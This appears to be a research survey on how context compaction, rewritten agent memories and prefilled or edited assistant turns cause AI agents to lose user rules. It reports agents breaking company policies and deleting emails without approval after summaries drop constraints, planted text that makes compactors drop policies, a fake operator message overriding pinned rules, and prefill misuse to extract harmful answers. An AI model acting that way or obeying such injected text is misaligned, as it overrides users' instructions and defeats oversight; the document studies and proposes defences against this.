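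*KVMem* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can't respond differently to two histories if the compactor *C* gives them the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). Suppose one user told the hotel agent not to book yet and another didn't, and both histories were summarized as "Next step: complete booking". The agent would be equally likely to book for either user, however carefully it read the summary.

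### Repeated summaries

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) pointed out in *What to Keep, What to Forget* that researchers had almost never measured the effect of repeated compaction. In Salle and colleagues' results, the first summary kept about two thirds of the rules, and about 36% remained after ten summaries. By a rough calculation, only about 2% (0.67¹⁰) would have remained if each later summary had independently lost a third of what was left. A rule that survives the first summary therefore seems much more likely to survive the next, perhaps because it now has its own line in a short text that the model can copy.

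Part of the gap comes from averaging over different models. If one model keeps 90% of its rules at each summary and another keeps 44%, the average is also 67%, but after ten summaries they would keep an average of 17%, not 2%, even with no tendency to copy. But the runs with many compactions came mostly from the GPT models, which lost more rules from the start, and this would lower the observed figure. The calculation still suggests that an operator with time to check only one summary should check the first.

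Copying doesn't protect the rules indefinitely. By the thirtieth summary, an average of 2.65 of the three rules were missing, and nothing in these runs restored a lost rule.

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports a faster decline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compressed 20 sets of instruction files for coding agents, taken from public software projects, halving their length each time. Its prompt included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word, but only 53% of the rules were left after one round and 10% after five.

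Five halvings leave about 3% of the original text, a much harsher limit than most harnesses would impose on their rules. The researchers also cut any output that ran over the permitted length before scoring it, so the model may have included some of the lost rules in the part that was cut. Here too, more rules survived than the roughly 4% (0.53⁵) that independent loss would predict.

### When a lost rule becomes a broken one

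*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures what agents do after losing a rule. Each of the nine test scenarios starts with a company policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work follows, and then the agent is asked to do something that would break the policy, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

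None of the seven models broke the policy while the full history was available. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. With no policy, they did what it would have forbidden in 47% of runs, since most of these requests are ordinary unless someone has forbidden them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 reached 59% after compaction, while GLM-5.1 stayed at 0%.

Chen then separated the runs by whether the policy stayed in the summary. This set also included runs with planted text meant to make the compactor drop the policy. The agents broke the policy in none of the 90 runs where it stayed in the summary and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. That 38% is almost the same as the 37% in the inbox test.

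In Chen's tests, the model that wrote the summary (the compactor) affected policy violations more than the model that acted as the agent. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, all three agents broke the policy in 7% to 13% of runs. When DeepSeek wrote it, they broke the policy in 33% to 93% of runs, with GLM-5.1 at 53%. GLM-5.1's good result in the main test therefore came from its summaries, and using a cautious agent won't make up for poor ones.

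Compaction raised violations of company-specific policies, such as spending limits and required regions, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Testing an agent only on obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the increase.

Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so 30% isn't a forecast for an ordinary deployment. When the summary limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of policies that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

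Salle and colleagues found much weaker effects in their longer runs. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, among rules that came up again, agents broke 7 of the 24 that had been dropped and 26 of the 137 that had been kept. Both differences could be due to chance. For Claude Opus 4.6, compaction can't be the main cause of rule-breaking, because in 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first summary.

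These results are compatible with Chen's because Chen always follows the compaction with a request that conflicts with the policy. In ordinary work that may never happen, and half of the constraints dropped in the coding sessions never came up again. A missing rule does little harm until the user asks for something it forbids or the agent plans to do it. Losing "Don't delete anything yet" is dangerous because the rest of the task leads toward deletion.

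The coding sessions also had 26 violations of constraints that were still in the summary and 7 of constraints that weren't, so preserving every instruction would have prevented only a minority of the violations.

### Keeping rules where the compactor can't reach them

The simplest remedy is to put rules where compaction won't change or remove them. Chen gave agents the same policies through different channels and then compacted the history. Violations didn't rise when the policy was in the system message, which the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was in a user message, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

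This works well for rules that the operator knows in advance. ProgramBench's rules, for example, could have gone in the system message, or the harness could have kept the first user message word for word, as *RECAP* does. But users think of new rules halfway through a job, and they usually can't edit the system message.

The operator can also keep a rule in a file, as long as the harness reloads the file after each compaction instead of relying on the agent to open it. Anything that can edit the file can change the rule, so the operator should consider whether the agent has that access.

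Asking the compactor to preserve instructions helps only partly. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every user constraint that should apply to later replies. On the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, so most of the constraints were still lost.

### Extracting and pinning constraints

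Wang and colleagues did much better with a separate *extractor*, a small model that keeps a list of constraints outside the conversation. They used Qwen3.5-9B without extra training. The extractor reads each user message as it arrives, along with the assistant's previous message so that it can interpret phrases like "do that going forward". They prompted it to judge whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If it clearly would, the extractor adds a one-sentence version to the list, unless the list already has it. After a compaction, the harness places the list after the summary.

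| | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the summary | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Constraints in the extractor's list | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| Compliance with the summary alone | 54.4% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Compliance with the list added | 96.2% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

The extractor is smaller than most of the models it outperformed, but its job is easier because it looks for one kind of thing in one message, while a compactor has to select what matters from 100,000 tokens. It is also fast, taking at most 13 seconds for a whole chat history.

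Both rewriting and shortening a history seem to cause the loss of constraints. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) infers from CONPACT and from the success of clearing old tool results that only rewriting does. But keeping just the last five turns rewrites nothing, and it lost nearly every constraint in CONPACT's main tests. The successful methods are all designed to keep the user's instructions. A compactor such as TC, which retains every user message, should keep them too, although a chat with hundreds of user messages would leave less room for anything else.

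*Pinning* means keeping protected text out of compaction and putting it back afterwards. In Chen's tests, pinning the policy reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted requests with the policy pinned, compared with 90% when it was just in the history.

Zerhoudi and colleagues apply the idea to whole instruction files. Their system, TypeCompact, labels each line as a constraint, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a past event. It keeps the first two types word for word and shortens the rest. If the protected lines don't fit, it reports the result as unsafe instead of dropping some without warning. When it cut files to half their original length, it kept all the constraints its classifier had identified, and over five rounds it kept about 96%.

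All these systems are weakest at recognizing constraints, because many important ones don't look like instructions. GPT-5.4-mini recognized nearly all safety rules phrased as commands, but only 62% of those phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Zerhoudi and colleagues raised this to 90% by asking instead whether removing the line would make some action unsafe. In a medical test with 200 scenarios, TypeCompact then preserved 95.5% of the safety information, compared with 81.0% for Sonnet's summaries. It did only slightly better on that test than simply cutting off the end of the text, which preserved 93.5%.

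Wang and colleagues' extractor has a related problem. They prompt it to leave out anything that concerns only the current task, which could easily include a temporary instruction like "don't book yet." Yue's instruction is an action constraint, and that type had the lowest retention of the five types, at 88%.

Users also change their minds. The extractor adds constraints and avoids duplicates, but its published procedure has no step for removing a constraint. If the hotel user later wrote "go ahead and book it", the instruction to wait would still be on the list, and the agent would have to work out which instruction was newer. Recording when the user gave each constraint, and letting the user see and edit the list, would help. It would also expose rules that nobody ever gave, which are the subject of *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*.

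An agent may still break a pinned rule. When Chen added a fake message from the operator canceling the pinned policies, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labeling the policies as impossible to override through anything in the conversation reduced this only to 10%.

### Restating the instruction

A user who notices a compaction can repeat the important instructions. This avoids the problem of extracting instructions from the history, because the user knows which ones still apply. Repeating them also puts them near the end of the context, where models follow them best. Harnesses could help by announcing each compaction and showing the user the summary before the agent continues.

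Restating a constraint after the summary has had mixed results. In CONPACT, it raised compliance to between 93% and 100%. In the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions, which is far too many for an action that can't be undone. The results may differ because CONPACT involves a single decision, while the inbox agent had to get through hundreds of emails and its user kept telling it to continue.

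### Checks outside the model

The remaining option is to have the harness enforce the instruction instead of relying on the model to comply. In the inbox test, the deletion tool ran whenever the agent called it. If the harness had held each call until the user approved it, neither set of sessions would have had unapproved deletions, whatever the summary contained. The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a button, because a harness that checked the conversation text for approval might have accepted the approval the agent wrote for itself.

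Such a check can block only what software can detect, such as a deletion, a payment or access to a folder. It can't easily determine whether the agent looked for a primary source before answering. Of CONPACT's five constraint types, it suits action constraints and some information constraints. Mistakes with these are also the hardest to reverse, so operators can reasonably rely on pinning for the rest.

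A fixed check also doesn't account for what a particular user wants. One of CONPACT's constraints is "Don't ask me to confirm before running commands", and a user who has said that won't want to approve every deletion. So some systems use the user's request to decide what to permit. If such a check reads the summary, it inherits the summary's errors. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, therefore give it only the user's messages, carried over word for word.

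## How to maintain a memory that is rewritten many times

A compaction summary usually serves one task, but an agent's memory may last for years. Each revision normally starts from the previous version, so a mistake made in March can still be there in October. By then, several models and people may have edited the memory.

### MemGPT

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) is based on the way operating systems move data between a computer's small working memory and its large disk. The context window holds fixed system instructions, a small block of notes called the *working context*, and a queue of recent messages that begins with a running summary of older ones. Outside the window, *recall storage* keeps every message and *archival storage* keeps longer texts that the agent has decided to save. The agent can search both.

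An ordinary program manages the queue. In the paper's example settings, it warns the agent when the window is 70% full, so that the agent can save anything important. At 100%, it removes enough messages to free half the window, and a model writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. If Sₙ is the summary after the nth eviction, Eₙ is the batch of messages removed at that point and M is the model, then

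Sₙ = M(Sₙ₋₁, Eₙ)

As with repeated compaction, a detail lost from one summary is missing from the next, but the original messages stay in recall storage indefinitely.

The user who wanted a quiet hotel in Lisbon can show what happens to a single fact.

1. **Append.** In March, the user mentions trying to stay under 150 euros a night. The agent calls a function that adds "Hotel budget: under 150 euros" to the working context.
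2. **Replace.** In April, the user writes "I can go up to 180 this time, there's a conference on". The agent calls another function with the old text and the new text, "up to 180 euros". In the code of MemGPT's successor, Letta, the program checks that the old text appears exactly once, makes the change and rebuilds the system prompt for the next turn, according to *Letta (MemGPT) Technical Research Report*.
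3. **Eviction.** The queue fills up and both messages leave the window. The new summary mentions that the user raised the budget for a trip to Lisbon. The summary after that mentions only the trip.

In September, the user asks for a hotel in Porto. The agent finds "Hotel budget: up to 180 euros" in its notes, with no date and no mention of a conference. The agent wrote that line itself and copied the number correctly. The message limiting that budget to one trip is still in recall storage, but the note gives the agent no reason to search for it.

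Search works well when something prompts the agent to look. Packer and colleagues asked questions that referred explicitly to one of five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of those conversations and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full record.

### Who writes the notes

In MemGPT, the agent writes its own working context, and a model writes the running summary when the queue manager calls it. In newer systems, more components write to memory.

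Letta introduced background agents that revise another agent's memory. Letta's *Sleep-time agents* describes a setup in which the primary agent gets search tools and a second agent, which runs after every five steps by default, gets the tools for editing the primary agent's notes. The primary agent therefore reads notes it didn't write. The second agent's default instructions, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, include "Make inferences based on the memory", so some notes may be conclusions that nobody stated in the conversation. Developers can also edit the notes directly in Letta.

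Letta now stores memory as text files under git, a version-control system that records every change. Both the agent and background subagents edit these files, and Letta calls the subagents' process dreaming. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes an optional setting that has the agent review the proposed changes first, which uses more tokens and doesn't involve the user. The sample file in Letta's *MemFS* begins "I am a Letta agent", and it would read the same no matter who had last edited it.

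Anthropic added its own version of dreaming in May 2026 (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Agents write to a memory store as they work. A dream then reads the store along with 1 to 100 past transcripts and writes a reorganized store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries and adding "new insights". The operator chooses the model for the dream, so one model may write notes that a different model reads. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the old store is left unchanged, so operators can review the new one and discard it. However, Anthropic's programming reference also lists a setting that overwrites the old store.

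Anthropic records who made each change to a memory, and its *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of author: an agent's session, a human user, an API key and a service account. The operator can look up these records, but an entry for a session identifies only the session, not the person who started it.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved individual facts during a conversation, often because the user asked it to. Now a background process reads past chats and keeps rewriting a profile of the user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes this profile as prose instead of a list. Users can correct the summary they see, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it may omit details the model can still use. The background process therefore writes most of what ChatGPT reads about a user, and the user corrects some of it.

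### How notes go wrong

An agent's notes can become misleading in at least six ways. The examples here are invented.

| Distortion | Original | Later note |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "A room over a bar is fine if it closes by ten" | "A room over a bar is fine" |
| Merged events | A noisy room in Lisbon in March, a bad breakfast in Porto in May | "Had a noisy room and a bad breakfast in Lisbon" |
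| Lost hedge | "Looks quiet, but I have not checked reviews" | "The Alba is quiet" |
| Lost date or source | "The hotel's website gave 132 euros on March 3" | "The Alba costs 132 euros" |
| Invented detail | The user asks twice about late check-in | "User works night shifts" |
| Stale fact | "I'm in Lisbon until Friday" | The same words, a month later |

Losing the source of a claim can change what an agent thinks it is allowed to do. If a supplier's email claims that refunds need no approval, and the agent's note says only "Refunds need no approval", the claim looks like company policy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which memory systems dropped this kind of restriction in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model. Labeling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

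Stale facts differ from the other five errors because they appear when nobody rewrites anything. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who mentions being in Singapore and, after returning home, still gets restaurant suggestions for Singapore. The remedy is to revise the note to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Each revision can introduce one of the other errors, but an operator can't avoid distortion just by rewriting less, because some unrevised facts will go stale.

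### Retelling experiments

Psychologists have studied repeated retelling since Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). In his serial reproduction experiments, one person reproduced a story or picture from memory, the next person worked from that reproduction, and so on. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021), which used the method with spoken language, describes the text as gradually coming to reflect "what people expect others to say".

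Under certain assumptions, a chain of retellings is equivalent to Gibbs sampling, a statistical method whose samples eventually stop depending on the starting point. The final version would then reflect only the expectations of the people retelling it. Researchers deliberately run such chains to measure people's expectations about things like musical rhythm, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) explains.

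Several studies have had language models pass text along a chain. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) ran six models for 50 generations, giving each generation the same task and the previous output. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate documents into other languages and back, and found that the repetition distorted the information. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) passed 20 texts through 15 retellings each under three sets of instructions, one of which did not mention accuracy, to test how much the wording of the task affected the result.

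MemGPT writes each running summary from the previous one, much as each retelling in Bartlett's experiments was based on the last, but it also adds new messages at each step. Those messages give the user a chance to correct mistakes, which Bartlett's experiments didn't allow. If the comparison holds, unusual facts are the most likely to be distorted. A note that a user likes hotels near nightclubs might eventually become a preference for quiet hotels, because most travelers prefer them.

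### Where errors enter

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested memory systems one stage at a time. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 fictional users whose jobs, health and tastes changed over the years, and labeled about 15,000 facts that a memory should contain. They checked whether each system stored the facts, updated them when they changed and used them to answer questions. GPT-4o scored the results. The table gives percentages for the shorter version of the test, which has about 160,000 tokens per user.

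| System | Facts stored | Accuracy of stored notes | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
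| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

The systems left the remaining questions unanswered. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which did best.

Systems missed updates far more often than they made wrong ones. Wrong updates were at most about 1% of the total, and fewer than 10% of the updates that a system attempted. In one missed update, a user reports that their health has worsened to "Poor", but the memory still lists it as "Good". Systems often missed updates because they had never stored the old fact.

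Some false notes came from the assistant's own replies. In one example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user's reply names Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark anyway. To measure resistance to such errors, Chen and colleagues had the assistant make false statements about the user that the user never confirmed. MemOS stored 55% of these statements. Memobase stored 19%, but it also stored few of the true facts. A system that saves more will generally save more mistakes, unless it checks whether the user or the assistant was the source.

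Scores have since improved, at least by providers' own measures. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's score rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate over time. Keeping facts current still seems harder than remembering them.

### Sudden collapse

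A model that rewrites a whole memory can lose nearly all of it at once, a failure that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call *context collapse* in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They saw it when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a memory of useful strategies, and in this test the model rewrote all of it at every step. At step 60, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61, the model reduced the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

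This is one case, and whole rewrites aren't always harmful. Dynamic Cheatsheet still averaged 51.9% across AppWorld, compared with 42.4% for the same agent without it. A harness could also catch this failure by refusing any rewrite that removes 99% of the text.

The paper's own system, ACE, keeps the memory as a list of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. A model proposes new items, and an ordinary program merges them into the list, so no model rewrites the whole text. ACE averaged 59.5% in the same comparison.

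### Gradual decline

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower kind of damage that a length check would miss. The researchers started with 19 visual puzzles from a version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. The model then worked through the same puzzles with the correct solutions available, updating a memory of general lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote the memory from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved all 19.

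The drop from 100% is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky. A repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a better estimate. Average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

Stronger models and more freedom didn't prevent the decline. In another test, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its notes over 400 steps.

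| Model | No memory | Best point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Choosing each model's best point afterwards makes the later drop look larger, and Sonnet 5 still finished better than it would have with no memory. But by step 400, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were doing worse than if they had never kept notes. Prompt length didn't cause the drop, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

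The errors resemble those in the table of distortions. Models merged lessons from puzzles that only looked alike and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. When they saw many similar puzzles, they wrote notes that worked for those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations.

To find out which part of the process caused the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted how GPT-5.4 could update the memory.

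| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes (the default) | 43.2 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6 |

The paper describes rewriting as the most damaging step, but banning it closed only about 7 points of the 33-point gap between the default and the raw records. Hiding the old notes closed another 20. The bigger problem therefore seems to be that bad notes influence new ones, which would also explain why deletion helped so much.

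Itemized notes don't fully solve this. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without a memory, 58% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 79% with ACE and 90% with the raw records of earlier attempts. But ACE beat the raw records in some AppWorld tests, including one with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Rewriting can also greatly improve recall. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a text memory recalled 14% of what it was asked about when its memory was not rewritten and 76% when a model rewrote it. Recall was still 60% when the experimenters corrupted details in more than a third of the passages that contained answers. The test used only three histories, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

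The two results probably differ because the agents had different alternatives to a rewritten memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues put the raw records into the context window, where the model could use all of them. An agent that recalls 14% evidently can't retrieve most of its history, so even a flawed rewrite is an improvement. The tasks differ too. The puzzle memories contained general lessons, which can do harm if applied too widely. That is less of a danger for a note about somebody's job in the other test, which measured recall.

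### Choosing a method, and what it costs

Itemized edits are usually better because they limit the damage from any one mistake and cost less, since the model writes only what is new. On a financial labeling task, ACE cost $2.90 in tokens, compared with $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, and took about a twelfth of the time. Neither helped on that task without correct answers to learn from. Without them, ACE scored 67.3%, below the 70.7% of the model with no memory, because it could not reliably distinguish good lessons from bad ones.

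A memory that is only ever added to fills up with duplicates and outdated entries, as Anthropic says of the notes its agents write while working. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which add-only memories did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while a system that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. Operators should therefore allow deletion even if they forbid rewriting.

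Each note should also have a date and a link to the message it came from. "Hotel budget: up to 180 euros (April 9, message 212)" uses a few more tokens than the bare figure, but the agent can easily check the original message before booking in Porto. When a model merges two notes, it has to keep both links. ChatGPT shows users some of the sources behind a personalized answer, although OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete.

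Operators can keep old versions of a memory without loading them into the context window, and Letta doesn't count git history toward its storage limits. Restoring a saved version undoes a collapse in seconds, but somebody has to notice the collapse first, and a gradual decline is harder to notice. Operators can look for one by occasionally running the same tasks with and without the memory.

Rebuilding the memory from the raw transcripts removes mistakes that have built up over many edits, but it is the most expensive option. Suppose an operator rebuilds after every 100 sessions. By session 1,000, the model has read 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 sessions, compared with 1,000 if it had read each session once. Anthropic's dreams cost roughly in proportion to the number and length of the transcripts, and one dream takes at most 100. A longer history needs several dreams, and if each starts from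 the previous one's output, mistakes can again pass from one to the next. A dream also reads the existing store, so it is only partly a fresh start.

Operators can save money by revising an agent's memory less often. Letta recommends running its background agent only every five or ten steps, because more frequent runs use many tokens for little benefit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and generalizing from them selectively, instead of after every interaction. The raw records alone may be enough for a short history, but an agent with a long history needs notes to help it find the relevant records, and it should still be able to open those records.

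Keeping transcripts makes it harder to forget something on purpose. If a user deletes a note but the conversation behind it remains, the next rebuild could put the note back. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory completely to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files and connected apps. An operator who rebuilds memories needs an equivalent procedure that also covers old versions of the memory.

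## How to write or edit turns in the agent's name

Summaries and memory notes describe what an agent has done. Operators can also write the agent's messages, either by starting its next reply or by adding or changing whole turns in its history. Users can similarly edit a reply or rewind a conversation.

### Why prefill works

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the server picks one. If x is the conversation and y₁ … yₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

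P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

With a prefill, the operator writes the first few tokens of a reply and the model generates the rest. The model predicts each token the same way no matter who chose the earlier ones, so it will continue an opening it might never have written itself.

LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to many providers' models. Its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* gives an example of a prefilled reply. The user asks, "Who won the world cup in 2022?" The operator adds a final assistant message containing only "Argentina" and marks it as a prefix. The model returns "won the FIFA World Cup in 2022." When the operator's program joins the two parts, they look like a single reply.

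The server needs to do very little to support this. Normally it closes the last message and adds a marker that opens a new assistant turn. In one Huawei Cloud interface, developers turn off both steps, so the model continues the last message.

A prefill doesn't completely determine the answer. If the operator had supplied "France", the model could still have written something true by continuing with "lost the final to Argentina". Other prefills leave the model less choice. In one of Anthropic's old examples, the user asks for the model's favorite color and the developer supplies an opening that ends in "it would be green because", so the model has to give reasons for a choice the developer made.

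Most uses are more practical. An operator may need to supply only an opening brace to force a data format. In an example from SiliconFlow, another company that hosts models, the prefill opens a block of Python code so that the model starts writing the program without an introduction. If a reply reaches the length limit, the operator can send back the unfinished text, which the model itself wrote, for it to continue. People also misuse prefills and edited turns, for example to obtain harmful answers or, as Anthropic reports, to copy a model's abilities without permission.

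### How Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic used to recommend prefill but later added to its guide that prefill didn't work with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. Models from Claude 4.6 on reject prefills altogether, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

The only reason Anthropic's guide gives is that newer models are capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses no longer need prefill. This explains why few customers would miss it, but not why the server refuses those who still want it. One possible reason is that several of the newest models always have reasoning turned on, and a prefill would fix the start of the answer before the model had reasoned about it. Another is to prevent misuse, but the guide mentions neither.

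| Former use of prefill | Anthropic's replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing a data format | Structured outputs, which restrict the reply to fields the operator defines |
| Sorting items into categories | Structured outputs or a tool that lists the permitted labels |
| Skipping introductions | An instruction in the system message |
| Resuming a cut-off reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks the model to continue |
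| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | A user message, a tool, or text added during compaction |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clear request |

These replacements keep the operator's words out of the agent's turn, so the agent can recognize instructions as such. They probably work least well for resuming a reply, because the model may repeat or rephrase text around the point where it resumes. Anthropic suggests retrying the request if the delay doesn't matter.

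Other providers still allow prefill. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers it as a beta feature and also lets the operator write the reasoning that comes before the answer. Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow support it too. LiteLLM lists Mistral and Anthropic as supporting it, but for Anthropic this is correct only for models before Claude 4.6.

Anthropic's ban applies only to the final turn. Operators can still put assistant messages earlier in the conversation, but on newer Claude models, changing earlier turns can make the model lose its stored reasoning.

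### Whole turns from elsewhere

An operator who wants short hotel listings might start the history with two invented exchanges in that style. The model is likely to follow the pattern, but its history will contain requests no user made. Anthropic recommends putting examples inside labeled tags so the model can tell them apart from instructions. This also avoids presenting them as real events.

Some writing tools let users edit a draft directly. If the harness saves the result as an assistant turn, the agent can continue from the current version, but it will mistake the user's changes for its own. If the agent writes that the Hotel Alba costs 132 euros and the user accidentally changes this to 123, the agent has no reason to suspect that somebody else typed the number. A harness could instead keep the original draft and add the edited version as a user message. This takes more tokens, but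 the agent can see who changed what.

Conversations also move between models. Anthropic advises developers who switch among its models to keep sending the whole conversation instead of storing a separate history for each model. A turn from another provider's model goes at the end, as ordinary text and tool calls. The operator may not have planned the switch, since a router can choose a different model or a server can fall back on one after a refusal. An agent's history can therefore contain another model's turns even if nobody meant to edit it.

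The new model receives the old one's visible words but often not its reasoning, so it may inherit a decision without the reasons for it. Operators can at least label the author. DeepSeek's format, for example, gives assistant messages an optional name field to distinguish participants with the same role.

### How a past answer affects the next one

An agent's previous answer can influence it without giving it any new information. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again. The second request either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also contained advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.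 The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer.

| Condition | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| All types of advice, first answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The last row suggests that Gemma favored the visible answer only when it took that answer to be its own. An operator who imports another model's turn without labeling it may therefore be giving that turn extra weight.

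Deleting an agent's past answer may make the agent easier to mislead as well as easier to correct. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as probability theory would justify. Its confidence in that answer ended up 0.30 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 too high when the answer was visible.

In another test, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it could answer perfectly, and replaced its answer with a wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time. It kept the error in the other quarter or so of cases, some of which may have been due to the advice. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favored their visible answers on the latitude questions. All of these models are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

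### Conversations that go wrong early

Early replies are often guesses, because the user hasn't given all the details yet. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance was 39% lower on average when users revealed a task over several turns than when they gave it all at once. The paper reports that models often made assumptions early, tried to give a final answer too soon, and then relied too heavily on it.

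Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the root cause is a gap between what users mean and what models understand. One way to compare the explanations is to remove the model's replies and keep the user's messages. Performance should recover if the replies are the problem, but not if the gap is, because users' piecemeal requests would be just as hard to interpret.

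Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with five models and 627 tasks in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Spreading a task over several turns had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so replacing the earlier replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss. This is a rough comparison because the two figures come from slightly different sets of conversations, but Liu and colleagues' explanation could still account for most of the loss.

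The average effect was small because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. On pass/fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%), which raised the overall success rate from 69% to 75%. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the right function calls and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, probably because later requests built on code in the earlier replies. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies.

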